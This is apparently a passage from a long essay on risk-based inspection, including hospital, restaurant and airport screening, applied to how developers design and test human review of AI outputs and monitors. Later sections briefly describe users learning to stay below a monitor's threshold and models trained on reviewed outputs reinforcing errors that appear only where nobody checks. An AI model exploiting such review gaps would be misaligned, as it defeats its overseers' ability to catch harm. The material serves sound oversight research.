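Trusts in the safer bands were slightly more likely to get poor inspection results. The score's AUROC for telling poor trusts from good ones was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Predicting poor results in bands 1 to 3 and good results elsewhere would have been correct 48% of the time, compared with 80% for predicting a poor result everywhere.

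If the CQC had inspected only providers in bands 1 to 3, it would have found poor care at 78% of its visits and had good reason to think the tool was excellent. We know the tool failed only because inspectors also visited the other 53 providers.

The tool did somewhat better with the worst trusts. Band 1 contained 6 Inadequate results, whereas 27 inspections chosen at random would have contained 3 or 4 on average. But the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.08), especially as it comes from the most favourable of several cut-offs the researchers tried. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool can't predict inspection results. The evidence supports them on poor care in general but is less clear on Inadequate trusts, because with only 13 cases the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.45 to 0.78, a range that includes both a useless score and a fairly good one. Even so,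 the tool placed 7 of those 13 cases outside its top band, so it shouldn't have been used to decide which hospitals went without an inspection.

### Possible reasons for the failure

The researchers couldn't tell from their data why the scores failed, but they suggest several explanations. The most obvious is that every indicator had equal weight. A trust with elevated risk on five death-rate indicators and nothing else would have scored 10 / 300 = 3.3% and gone into band 5, while one with mild problems on 21 minor indicators would have scored 7% and gone into band 1. Weighting the indicators isn't enough on its own, though. *Wisdom of patients*, an article on predicting the quality of care from patients' feedback, notes that the CQC's earlier tool did weight its hundreds of indicators and was heavily criticised for its complexity and for poor and outdated information.

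Most of the data also described whole trusts, so the average could hide one bad ward. The data were old too, since inspectors arrived an average of 77 days after the CQC published the score, and the figures behind the score were older still. The wait was 92 days for trusts that turned out to be Inadequate and 71 for those that turned out to be Good, a difference that is probably too small to explain the result.

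The indicators and the inspectors may have measured different things. Inspectors ask whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, and it's hard to see how they could judge most of that from a vaccination rate. Or the tool may have been right and the inspectors wrong. *Accounting for failure*, a study of risk-based regulation in the health service, describes long-standing doubts about inspectors' objectivity and credibility, and hospitals that gave visitors special treatment.

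These explanations call for different fixes. Griffiths and colleagues suggest first using machine learning to look for a combination of indicators that would have predicted past inspection results. This would take little work, but with 150 indicators and 103 inspections, a flexible model could easily find weights that fit the past results by chance. If the ratings themselves are unreliable, better weights won't help. The CQC could check the ratings' reliability by having two teams rate the same trusts independently.

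If no score works, the researchers would rather have the CQC keep inspecting every trust, or choose trusts at random, even if each trust then waits longer for its next visit. But the CQC, which faced a 13% budget cut by 2019, planned to rely more on data to choose its targets.

The government's ten-year health plan now proposes an AI warning system that would monitor data in real time and prompt rapid inspections. Pulse asked Bola Owolabi, the CQC's chief inspector of primary care, whether this risked repeating Intelligent Monitoring. She replied that it would not be a "surveillance system wanting to catch people out" (*CQC will use AI to prompt inspection*). Her answer may reassure doctors about the CQC's motives, but it doesn't address whether the alerts will predict poor care, and real-time data would fix only the delay.

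### Chicago's restaurant forecasts

Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses. They find a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature, in roughly 15% of inspections. To find these violations sooner, the city trained a model on about 17,000 past inspections to predict which visits would reveal one.

The test described in the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* was sensibly designed because it used inspections from after the training period and included low-scoring restaurants. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 businesses in their usual order and found critical violations at 258. Analysts then reordered those visits on paper, with the highest scores first. In the new order, 69% of the violations fell in the first half of the visits, compared with 55% in the real order. Inspectors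 would have found violations an average of seven and a half days earlier.

It was still a simulation, which assumes that an inspector would have found the same violation on a different day. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, point out that violations involving food temperature are more common in summer, so the date probably matters. More seriously, they found that the model's strongest predictor was the inspector's identity.

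The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups named after colours to hide their identities. In the training data, the Purple group found critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and the Brown group in 2.4%. The model is a logistic regression, in which each input multiplies the odds of a violation by the exponential of its coefficient. The coefficient was 1.555 for Purple and −1.306 for Brown, so changing a restaurant's inspector from Brown to Purple multiplied its predicted odds by e^2.861, or about 17. A critical or serious violation at the last visit multiplied them by about 1.5 at most. A restaurant with a 5% predicted chance of a violation under Brown would have a 48% chance under Purple.

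Kannan and colleagues took the inspector variable to mean the inspector who made the previous visit. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) took it to mean the inspector who makes the visit being predicted. The city's list of predictors supports the second reading, since it includes "Inspector assigned". If that reading is right, the model's inputs identified the inspector whose judgment it was predicting.

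The published group sizes and rates allow a rough check of how much this could matter. Scheduling visits only by inspector group, from the strictest (Purple) to the most lenient, would have put about 76% of the violations in the training data in the first half of the visits, which is more than the model achieved in its test. This figure is inflated because the city formed the groups using the same data, but it suggests that inspectors' habits could account for the whole improvement.

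There is good evidence that the inspectors differed more than the restaurants did. Singh and colleagues tested whether Purple's inspectors had dirtier restaurants by looking at restaurants that more than one group had visited. Purple found critical violations in 40% of its visits to them, almost exactly its usual rate. When Brown and Purple inspected the same restaurant one after the other, Purple often found a violation where Brown had not, and the reverse was much rarer. Brown's inspectors were not necessarily careless, because an inspector can help the owner fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it.

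The strict inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city, so the model would have scheduled visits there earlier and visits to other areas later. In two of Chicago's nine areas, inspectors would have found violations at least ten days later than the city average. Retraining the model without the inspector groups only partly solved this, because other inputs, such as local conditions, are correlated with who inspects where. Ranking the visits separately within each group of inspectors worked better, nearly removing the differences between groups. Inspectors would still have found violations earlier than under the original schedule, though not as early as under the city's model.

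Results since the city adopted the model in 2015 don't settle whether it works. Inspectors cited critical violations more often on both routine visits and visits prompted by complaints. Kannan and colleagues would have expected inspectors to find fewer problems on complaint visits if they were catching them sooner on routine ones. They think stricter training or a change in the mix of restaurants could explain both increases.

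### Boston's trial and the value of customer reviews

To add information from outside the health department, Boston and the review site Yelp ran a prize competition for algorithms that predict violations from Yelp data and past inspections. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing City Government*, report that 364 ordinary inspections after entries closed found a weighted total of 3,604 violations, counting a minor violation as 1, a major one as 2 and a severe one as 5. They estimated that the winning algorithm would have raised the total to 5,406, or 50% more, but this figure is a prediction and not a count of what inspectors found.

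*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a field trial that the city then ran in February and March 2016. The inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their own area, then received a list that mixed their top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm was the runner-up from the competition, which used past inspections and Yelp data. The other used only each restaurant's average number of past violations.

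| Source of the recommendation | Weighted violations per inspection | Share of recommended restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own ranking | 8.2 | 61% |
| Average of past violations | 12.2 | 32% |
| Past violations and Yelp data | 12.7 | 31% |

Both algorithms outperformed the inspectors by about 50%, and their difference was well within the margin of error. The trial was too small to rule out some benefit from the Yelp data, but most of the gain evidently came from a simple average. The algorithms ranked restaurants within each area, which had only one or a few inspectors, so differences in inspectors' strictness across the city can't explain much of the result.

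Inspectors ignored about two thirds of the algorithms' suggestions, which makes the comparison less certain. If they skipped restaurants they knew to be clean, the ones they visited would make the algorithms look better than they were. However, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the trial, found that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other goals of the department, and that this didn't substantially improve the outcome.

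The idea of using reviews came from a study of Seattle restaurants. *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013) reported that the words in Yelp reviews could separate hygienic from unhygienic restaurants with more than 80% accuracy, better than past inspections could. *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) reanalysed the Seattle data and found that this result depended on which inspections the study had included. The 2013 study had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, half with a perfect score of zero and half with extremely bad penalty scores above 50. Altenburger and Ho compare this to predicting grades using only straight-A students and dropouts.

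The study had also selected the clean restaurants in the order of the data file, so the same few restaurants appeared repeatedly and a model could learn their names. When Altenburger and Ho selected the clean inspections at random, the accuracy of predictions from reviews fell from 83% to 69%, just below the 71% for predictions from past inspections. On the full data, accuracy was 62% for reviews and 67% for past inspections. Adding reviews to a model that already included past inspections, cuisine and location did not significantly improve it. Even that model explained only about 17% of the variation in scores, so a ranking of restaurants based on it would probably be imprecise.

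Reviews may still help with particular hazards. A study of New York restaurants, summarized in INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), found that reviews contain useful information about problems customers can notice, such as pests and spoiled food, but little about less visible ones. User complaints about an AI system probably have the same limits, because users will notice a rude answer far more often than a subtle security flaw in code.

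### Testing a monitor's scores

AI developers can avoid the mistakes in these studies by reviewing a random sample from each part of the score range. For example, if a monitor scores 10,000 transcripts, reviewers could read 100 chosen at random from each of three score ranges.

| Monitor's score | Transcripts | Read | Problems found | Estimated problems in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
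| Middle | 2,500 | 100 | 6 | 150 |
| Low | 7,000 | 100 | 2 | 140 |

The problem rate rises from 2% to 6% to 30%, so the monitor ranks transcripts far better than Intelligent Monitoring ranked hospitals. But if the reviewers can read only the 500 transcripts in the high range, their queue will contain about 150 of the 440 problems, a recall of 34%. They couldn't calculate the recall without the samples from the middle and low ranges.

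The two problems found in the low range strongly affect the recall estimate because each stands for 70. With 2 problems in 100 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the low range could contain fewer than 20 problems or nearly 500. Recall could then be as high as 47% or as low as 19%, even if the estimates for the other ranges are right. Reviewers should read more transcripts from the low range to narrow this down, although it will feel like a waste of time because nearly all of them will be fine.

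The developers should also compare the monitor with a simple rule, such as putting first the transcripts in which the agent tried to delete files or change permissions. They can use the same 300 labels. If the rule's top 500 included 24 of the problems that reviewers found in the high range and 1 from the middle, it would catch an estimated 24 × 5 + 25 = 145 problems. The monitor would then hardly be worth the cost of running, since its total is 150.

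Reviewers shouldn't see the scores while they do this. Kannan and colleagues worry that a Chicago inspector who noticed a restaurant near the top of the schedule might inspect it more strictly, which would make the prediction come true. A reviewer who knows that a monitor gave a transcript a high score could also judge it more strictly.

### When reviewers disagree

All these tests use human judgments as the correct answers, and people who rate the harm of AI outputs often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four people rated prompts. Alpha was 0.63 for how harmful a prompt was and between 0.43 and 0.56 for measures of severity. In the model evaluation, raters disagreed on 143 of 525 cases.

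The raters disagreed partly because some were stricter than others, as in Chicago. One rater's median score for harm was 2 and another's was 4, but they put the categories of harm in almost the same order. Developers can therefore have some confidence in a ranking of types of harm, but much less in the order of two individual outputs, particularly if different people rated them.

Agreement also depends on which model produced the outputs. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), alpha was 0.80 overall, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. For Pixtral 12B, raters disagreed notably at the severe end of the scale, which matters most for a review queue. Low alpha can partly reflect a lack of variety in the ratings, as when a model rarely says anything harmful. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also used a measure that allows for lopsided data, and still found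 that raters agreed less about some models than others. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers who agreed about one model will agree about the next.

Precise definitions may help. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians rated possible medical actions on a nine-point scale with established definitions of appropriateness and harm, and 95.5% of their judgments agreed. However, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 counted as agreement, and the figure makes no allowance for chance, so the standard is looser than it sounds. The researchers also lowered the severity of an AI system's recommendation by one grade unless all the raters agreed on the higher one. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a review queue it would lower the rank of cases where only one person has noticed something serious.

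Unreliable labels limit how good any score can appear. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain real problems, and a perfect monitor ranks those 100 at the top. A reviewer recognizes 80% of real problems and wrongly reports a problem in 5% of harmless transcripts. The reviewer will confirm 80 of the top 100 and report problems in 45 of the remaining 900. The monitor will appear to have caught 80 of 125 problems, a recall of 64%, although it made no mistakes. Two such reviewers would agree on 88% of the transcripts if their errors were independent, so the labels would look reliable on the usual check of agreement.

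If a monitor scores higher than this limit, the developers should suspect that it has learned the reviewers' habits, as Chicago's model did. They can make this less likely by assigning transcripts to reviewers at random and keeping reviewers' identities out of the monitor's inputs.

They can also raise the limit by having three people read each transcript in the test sample and taking the majority view. With the same error rates, the perfect monitor's apparent recall rises from 64% to 93%. Three readings per transcript would take far too much time for the daily queue, but they are practical for a few hundred test transcripts. The majority view helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes, because reviewers who all miss the same subtle flaw will agree that the transcript is harmless.

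## Airport screening: rare threats and people who adapt

Airport screeners search for weapons and explosives that very few passengers carry, and those who do may have studied the checks beforehand. The same travellers also return month after month. Each of these conditions can make it a mistake to screen passengers in order of risk score, starting with the highest.

### Checking the same people again and again

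In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press worked out how screeners should use risk scores when people keep passing through and nobody records who has already been checked. He assumed a population with exactly one offender.

Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the offender and qᵢ the probability that each check falls on person i. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, just as rolling a six with a die takes six rolls on average. The expected number of checks, averaged over everyone who might be the offender, is Σ pᵢ/qᵢ.

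Moving a tiny probability ε from person j to person i shortens the expected search by about ε × pᵢ/qᵢ² and lengthens it by about ε × pⱼ/qⱼ². If these two amounts differ, moving probability in one direction or the other shortens the search overall. At the best values of q, pᵢ/qᵢ² is therefore the same for everybody, so qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. The expected number of checks is then (Σ√pᵢ)².

Suppose one person has a 0.25 probability of being the offender and 75 others have 0.01 each. Screeners following the square-root rule would check the first person five times as often as each of the others, although that person is 25 times as likely to be the offender.

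| Rule | Average checks if the main suspect is guilty | Average checks if somebody else is | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no records | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Proportional to p, no records | 4 | 100 | 76 |
| Proportional to √p, no records | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| Each person once, in random order | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Each person once, highest p first | 1 | 39 | 29.5 |

Proportional selection does no better than ignoring the scores, because it keeps rechecking the main suspect even when that person is innocent. Square-root selection wastes fewer checks and is also safer if the scores are wrong. For example, if all 76 people are equally likely to be the offender, it takes about 79 checks, compared with about 99 for proportional selection.

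In this example, keeping records of who has been checked reduces the number of checks more than using scores does. Checking each person once in random order takes far fewer checks than the best rule without records, and adding the scores saves only nine more checks.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, criticize the loose mathematics of Press's models but derive the same optimum. They also allow for checks that miss the offender. If s is the chance that a check recognizes the offender, the best q without records is proportional to √(p/s), so people whose guilt is harder to recognize get more checks. With records, screeners should next check the person with the highest p × (1 − s)ᵐ × s, where m is the number of clean checks that person has had. If s is 0.5 in the example, they should check the main suspect five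 times before checking anybody else. This makes sense only if each repeat check has an independent chance of catching what earlier checks missed.

### One chance to stop a threat

Press's rule minimizes the number of checks before discovery, which suits a long hunt for a fugitive. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that someone who brings a bomb to an airport will use it on the flight they are about to board, so screeners should minimize the chance that this person gets past them that day. If the probabilities are accurate, screeners can do this by checking the people with the highest p.

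In Meng's example, screeners can check 220 of 880 travellers. Forty travellers each have a 1/100 probability of being the offender, 200 each have a 1/400 probability, and 640 each have a 1/6,400 probability. The table gives the chance that the offender escapes every check. Meng calculated the first row, and the others follow from the same probabilities if the offender comes through screening every time.

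| Times the offender passes through | Always the top 220 | Square root | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 75% |
| 5 | 15% | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Always checking the top 220 travellers is the best rule for one flight but the worst for twenty, because screeners never check the other 660. Meng proves that the rule that minimizes the offender's chance of escape approaches uniform selection as the number of rounds grows. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) reports Press's conclusion that profiling does no better than uniform sampling. The mathematics supports that conclusion only when screeners select travellers in proportion to risk, draw repeatedly and keep no records. As Meng acknowledges, there are stronger arguments against racial profiling.

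Most AI outputs resemble the single flight. Reviewers read a code change or a finished transcript once, know which ones they have read, and can start with the highest expected harm if they have a batch to sort. Hoogstrate and Klaassen give the example of a ship with 5,000 containers. Customs officers can check the containers in order of risk if they unload them all first, but not if they have to decide on each one as it comes off. A system that approves an agent's actions one at a time can't sort them either, because it has to decide on each action as it arrives.

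Accounts, agents and tools are more like frequent travellers. They produce new sessions every day, and a harmless session on Monday doesn't show that Tuesday's will be harmless, so records of past checks are less conclusive. Developers could make each account's chance of review proportional to the square root of its expected harm. If account i has probability pᵢ of misuse, that misuse does hᵢ units of harm between one check and the next, and qᵢ is the account's chance of review, then the sum to minimize is Σ pᵢhᵢ/qᵢ, and the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢhᵢ). An account with 100 times the expected harm of another would get ten times as many reviews. But if a single session could do grave harm, Meng's objection applies and reviewers should check the riskiest sessions first.

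Hoogstrate and Klaassen point out that frequent flyers pass inspectors more often, so inspectors should select them less often on each trip. Reviewers should make the same adjustment for busy accounts. If two accounts have the same expected harm but one runs ten times as many sessions, reviewers should select each of the busier account's sessions a tenth as often. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of sessions, the busier account has ten times the expected harm and should get about three times as many reviews in total.

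### Attackers who learn the rule

All these rules treat the probabilities as fixed, but people who want to get past a check can change their behaviour once they know the rule. Suppose two roads lead to an airport and the police can staff one checkpoint, which stops any attack on its road. An attack via the main road would do 100 units of harm, and one via the side road would do 50. Attackers can watch for weeks, so they know how often the police guard each road, but not which road the police will guard today.

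If the police rank the roads by harm, they guard the main road every day, and attackers take the side road and do 50 units of harm. Tossing a coin each day is no better, because attackers then take the main road and do 0.5 × 100 = 50 units on average. If the police instead guard the main road on a share a of days and the side road on the rest, the expected harm is 100 × (1 − a) by the main road and 50 × a by the side road. Attackers choose the road with the larger expected harm, so the police do best by making the two equal, at a = 2/3. The expected harm is then about 33 units by either road, and attackers gain nothing from having watched.

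Randomizing helps less if checks miss many attacks. If the checkpoint stops only half of them, the police should guard the main road every day, which holds the expected harm to 50. Guarding it two days in three would raise the expected harm from an attack by the main road to 67. An AI developer should therefore know how often reviewers recognize a severe problem before moving reviews away from the outputs that could do the most damage.

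The airport police in Los Angeles began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to solve larger versions of this game. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes how the program chose sites for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, from November 2007, terminals for dog patrols. ARMOR weighs the chance of catching an attacker at each place against the damage an attack would do. It does this for several types of attacker, and the police have to estimate how likely each type is. It then calculates how often to guard each place and draws a schedule at random. Officers can override the schedule, but the program warns them if they keep choosing an option that should be rare or ruling out one that should be common.

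Attacks on any one airport are too rare to tell whether ARMOR prevented any, and its schedules depend on rough estimates of harm. But unlike the IRS's risk score, ARMOR doesn't depend on secrecy, because attackers who know all the probabilities still can't tell where today's checkpoint will be.

### Who adapts to AI review

Most faults in AI outputs don't change according to where reviewers look. A bug stays in the same file even if reviewers always check that file first, so developers lose little by using a predictable queue to catch ordinary mistakes.

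People who misuse a model can adapt by trying again and learning from what happened. If reviewers read only sessions above a certain risk score, someone who learns to stay below it avoids review. Also reviewing a small random sample gives every session some chance of being read. If an account misuses a model in 100 sessions and each has a 2% chance of random review, there is an 87% chance that a reviewer will open at least one of them.

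A model may adapt too, if its developers reward outputs that pass review. Training then reinforces whatever passes, including errors that reviewers overlook, and this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Choosing outputs for review at random makes it harder for training to favour bad behaviour that appears only where nobody checks. Random selection doesn't help with errors that reviewers fail to recognize even in the outputs they check. If specialists reread random transcripts to find such errors, developers should keep the findings out of training.

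### Missing what rarely appears

These calculations leave out a disadvantage of random checks. Nearly every item in a random sample is harmless, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of artificial baggage images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

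The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a later study in which Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and searchers got feedback on their answers. This also produced more false alarms.

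Most later experiments also find that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from harmless objects. The direction of this shift is well established, but the estimate of its average size is probably too large, since small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is an exception to the general pattern. It found no increase in misses, perhaps because its task was easy.

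How often people spot a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

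The effect of rarity on people who review AI outputs is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where searchers learned the right answer after every image, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there had been nothing to find. People who review AI outputs seldom learn the right answer so quickly. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and they began to include milder cases in the rare category. Reviewers who decide whether a transcript is harmful are both searching and sorting, so a long run of harmless transcripts could make them either miss more or flag more. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits the first pattern, but they may just have been tired.

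### False threats in real baggage

Real threats are rare in airport screening, so airports add fake ones. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that screeners see a message when they find a projected threat, miss one, or report a threat where the machine projected none. The practice is current, and govdiff's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), which tracks changes to the British government's list of approved image libraries, records new approvals in July 2026.

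The system trains screeners and measures their performance, and American screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, students searched 150 ordinary displays for two letters, each of which appeared in 10% of them. The researchers then mixed in 50 planted displays, of which 80% contained one letter and 20% the other.

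The students' detection rate for the first letter in ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the second letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%. In an earlier experiment, planting only one of the letters did not improve detection of the other. Eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they saw more often in the planted displays, which may explain that result.

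Letters are much simpler than luggage or transcripts, so the size of these gains may not carry over. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at real airports detected more threats where image projection had been adopted than where it had not, but the American performance data are secret. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not beat having two people read each scan. But a second reader doubles the work, and few AI developers have reviewers to spare.

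### Seeded test items for AI reviewers

AI developers can do the same by placing known problems, called seeded test items, among the real outputs and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic, for example, has used seeded transcripts when monitoring its own agents.

Ranking transcripts by risk makes problems less rare for the people reviewing the queue. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, about 440 of which had problems, 30% of the 500 highest-scoring transcripts had problems, compared with 4.4% of the whole. A random sample would have problems at about the lower rate, so reviewers may be less alert when reading it, even though developers want an unbiased count from it.

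Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the problems in the queue but only 60% of those in a separate random sample of 1,000 transcripts. They find 135 of the 150 problems in the queue and about 26 of the 44 in the sample. From the sample, the developers estimate that all 10,000 transcripts contain 260 problems, so they calculate the queue's recall as 135/260, or 52%. The queue actually contains 150 of about 440 problems, or 34%. Because of the reviewers' misses, the developers underestimate how many problems the AI system causes and overestimate the share its monitor catches.

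Seeded items let the developers correct for the problems reviewers miss. If the developers place 100 known problems in the random sample and reviewers catch 60 of them, dividing the 26 real findings by 0.6 gives about 43, close to the true 44. The developers have to leave the seeded items out of the count. They also need seeded problems that are as hard to recognize as the real ones. If the seeded problems were so obvious that reviewers caught 95%, the corrected figure would be only 27.

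The number of seeded items needed depends on whether they are meant to measure detection or keep reviewers alert. If reviewers detect 60% of them, 100 seeded items give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. With 20, the margin is about 21 points, too wide to compare two reviewers or notice a moderate decline. Keeping reviewers alert may take more. In the experiment with two letters, planted displays made up a quarter of everything the students saw, which would be a large share of the work if reviewing time were limited.

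An easier precaution is to mix the random transcripts into the queue unmarked and hide all the risk scores. If reviewers read 450 transcripts from the top of the queue and 50 random ones in a single stream, about 27% of what they read will be problems, and they will have less reason to skim the random ones. Seeded items are still useful because seeing common problems may not prepare reviewers for rare ones, and someone who sees sloppy code all day could still overlook an agent that copies out passwords.

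Developers should therefore seed severe and unusual problems far more often than they occur in reality, and keep changing the selection so that reviewers don't learn to look only for familiar ones. Seeding a few harmless transcripts that look suspicious would show whether reviewers are flagging too much. Developers also need to keep a list, hidden from reviewers, of the seeded items, so that nobody suspends a customer's account over an incident that never happened.

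## Experiments in ranking AI answers for human checking

Researchers who plant errors in a set of AI answers know which answers are wrong, so they can measure exactly what a review queue misses. *Risk Is Not Review Value* used this method to compare ranking by risk with ranking by review value. The test set contained correct and incorrect answers built from each of 120 facts, which came from two public datasets, one about financial tables and one about scientific claims. Half of the 720 answers were wrong, and the review budget was 20%, or 144 answers. No people took part, so an answer counted as reviewed if the ranking selected it.

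### Ranking answers by ease of correction

The researchers calculated each answer's priority as

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost

Risk is a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be wrong. Ease of correction is the product of two scores, also from 0 to 1, for how clearly the evidence shows what needs changing and how close it comes to allowing only one correction. Every answer had a cost of 1, so cost did not affect the ranking. The researchers chose the ease and impact values themselves, one pair for each type of error. The table also gives the results by error type from one run of the review-value ranking.

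| Type of error | Ease | Impact | Ease × impact | Wrong answers | Reviewed | Repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 60 | 13 | 32 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 120 | 45 | 0 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The first outcome measure is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. It can't go below 60% here, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 wrong answers. The second is the share of wrong answers left unrepaired. A wrong answer counts as repaired only if it was in the queue and a fixed rule could restore the right answer from the evidence.

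| Ranking | Wrong answers unreviewed | Wrong answers exposed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Review value, using the true errors | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Both rankings filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But only about 43 answers in the risk queue were repairable, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue.

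However, ranking by review value left more serious errors unreviewed. When the researchers weighted each wrong answer by its impact, the unreviewed share rose from 0.549 under risk ranking to 0.668 under review value. Every answer with an overstated scope stayed out of the queue. Even an answer that is certain to overstate its scope scores only 0.18, so it ranks below an answer with a 20% chance of containing a changed number.

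Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what reviewers are allowed to do. The second measure gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer. If reviewers can withhold answers before users see them, catching an error is enough, whether or not a rule could repair it. In that case, the two rankings catch nearly the same number of errors, and ranking by risk is better when the impact of those errors is counted. Ranking by review value is better for a team that has to correct answers and send them out.

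The artificial errors also favour review value. The type of error determined the ease value and largely determined whether a repair rule existed, so a ranking that put changed numbers higher was bound to do well on a measure that rewards fixing them. When the researchers raised both components of ease by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888, against 0.881 for risk). With random changes of up to 0.3, review value still came out ahead 84% of the time. Removing telltale wording from the answers cut the gap between the rankings from 0.165 to 0.077.

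In a smaller test with 200 answers, an AI model supplied the risk scores. Ranking by those scores alone also left all 17 overstated-scope errors unreviewed, so better ease values would not have been enough to find them. In this test, ranking by the full review value reduced the impact-weighted share of unreviewed errors from 0.688 to 0.643, so it doesn't always put more serious errors at a disadvantage.

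The experiment shows that two queues can catch the same number of errors but differ greatly in how many of those errors are fixable. It can't show how much harm ranking by review value would prevent in practice, because nobody measured how often real reviewers correct each type of error or how long they take. A company could get both figures from its own review records.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

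The fixed-budget test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. People compared pairs of AI answers on four criteria, including task performance and safety, and then named an overall winner or called a tie. A formula predicted each person's overall choice from their four ratings by picking the answer that won on more criteria. These predictions were the verdicts under review, so the test involved no AI judge. Of 26,710 verdicts, 487 named the wrong winner, and another 1,548 named a winner where the person had called a tie.

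The researchers estimated risk from 18,674 verdicts in an earlier release of the data. In one version, each pattern of ratings got its own estimate:

risk = (past errors with this pattern + 20 × average error rate) / (past verdicts with this pattern + 20)

The 20s keep a pattern with few past cases close to the average. The researchers then ranked the verdicts in the later release and compared that ranking with those produced by simpler rules. One of these rules put verdicts with conflicting criteria ahead of the rest and sorted each group by how close the result was, closest first.

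| Share of verdicts reviewed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong winners caught, learned risk | 14% | 38% | 59% | 75% |
| Wrong winners caught, simple rule | 6% | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| All errors caught (including ties), learned risk | 5% | 20% | 37% | 63% |
| All errors caught (including ties), simple rule | 3% | 14% | 26% | 51% |

The learned score helps find wrong winners mainly when the review budget is tiny. With a 10% budget, it barely beats the simple rule, much as in Boston's restaurant trial. It is clearly better than the rule at finding missed ties, which don't always involve conflicting criteria.

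Wrong winners quickly become rarer further down the queue. About one in four verdicts in the first 1% has the wrong winner, compared with about one in 34 in the second 10%.

The scores worked on the later release, but this was a fairly easy test because both releases used the same criteria and formula and had similar rates of wrong winners (2.3% and 1.9%, excluding ties). Whose ratings were used mattered much more. On a different dataset, the winner under a stricter formula differed from people's overall choices in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the formula used their own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of three others. If an AI model supplied the ratings, many errors would probably come from the ratings, and a risk score based on them might not detect those errors.

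### Review when the data have changed

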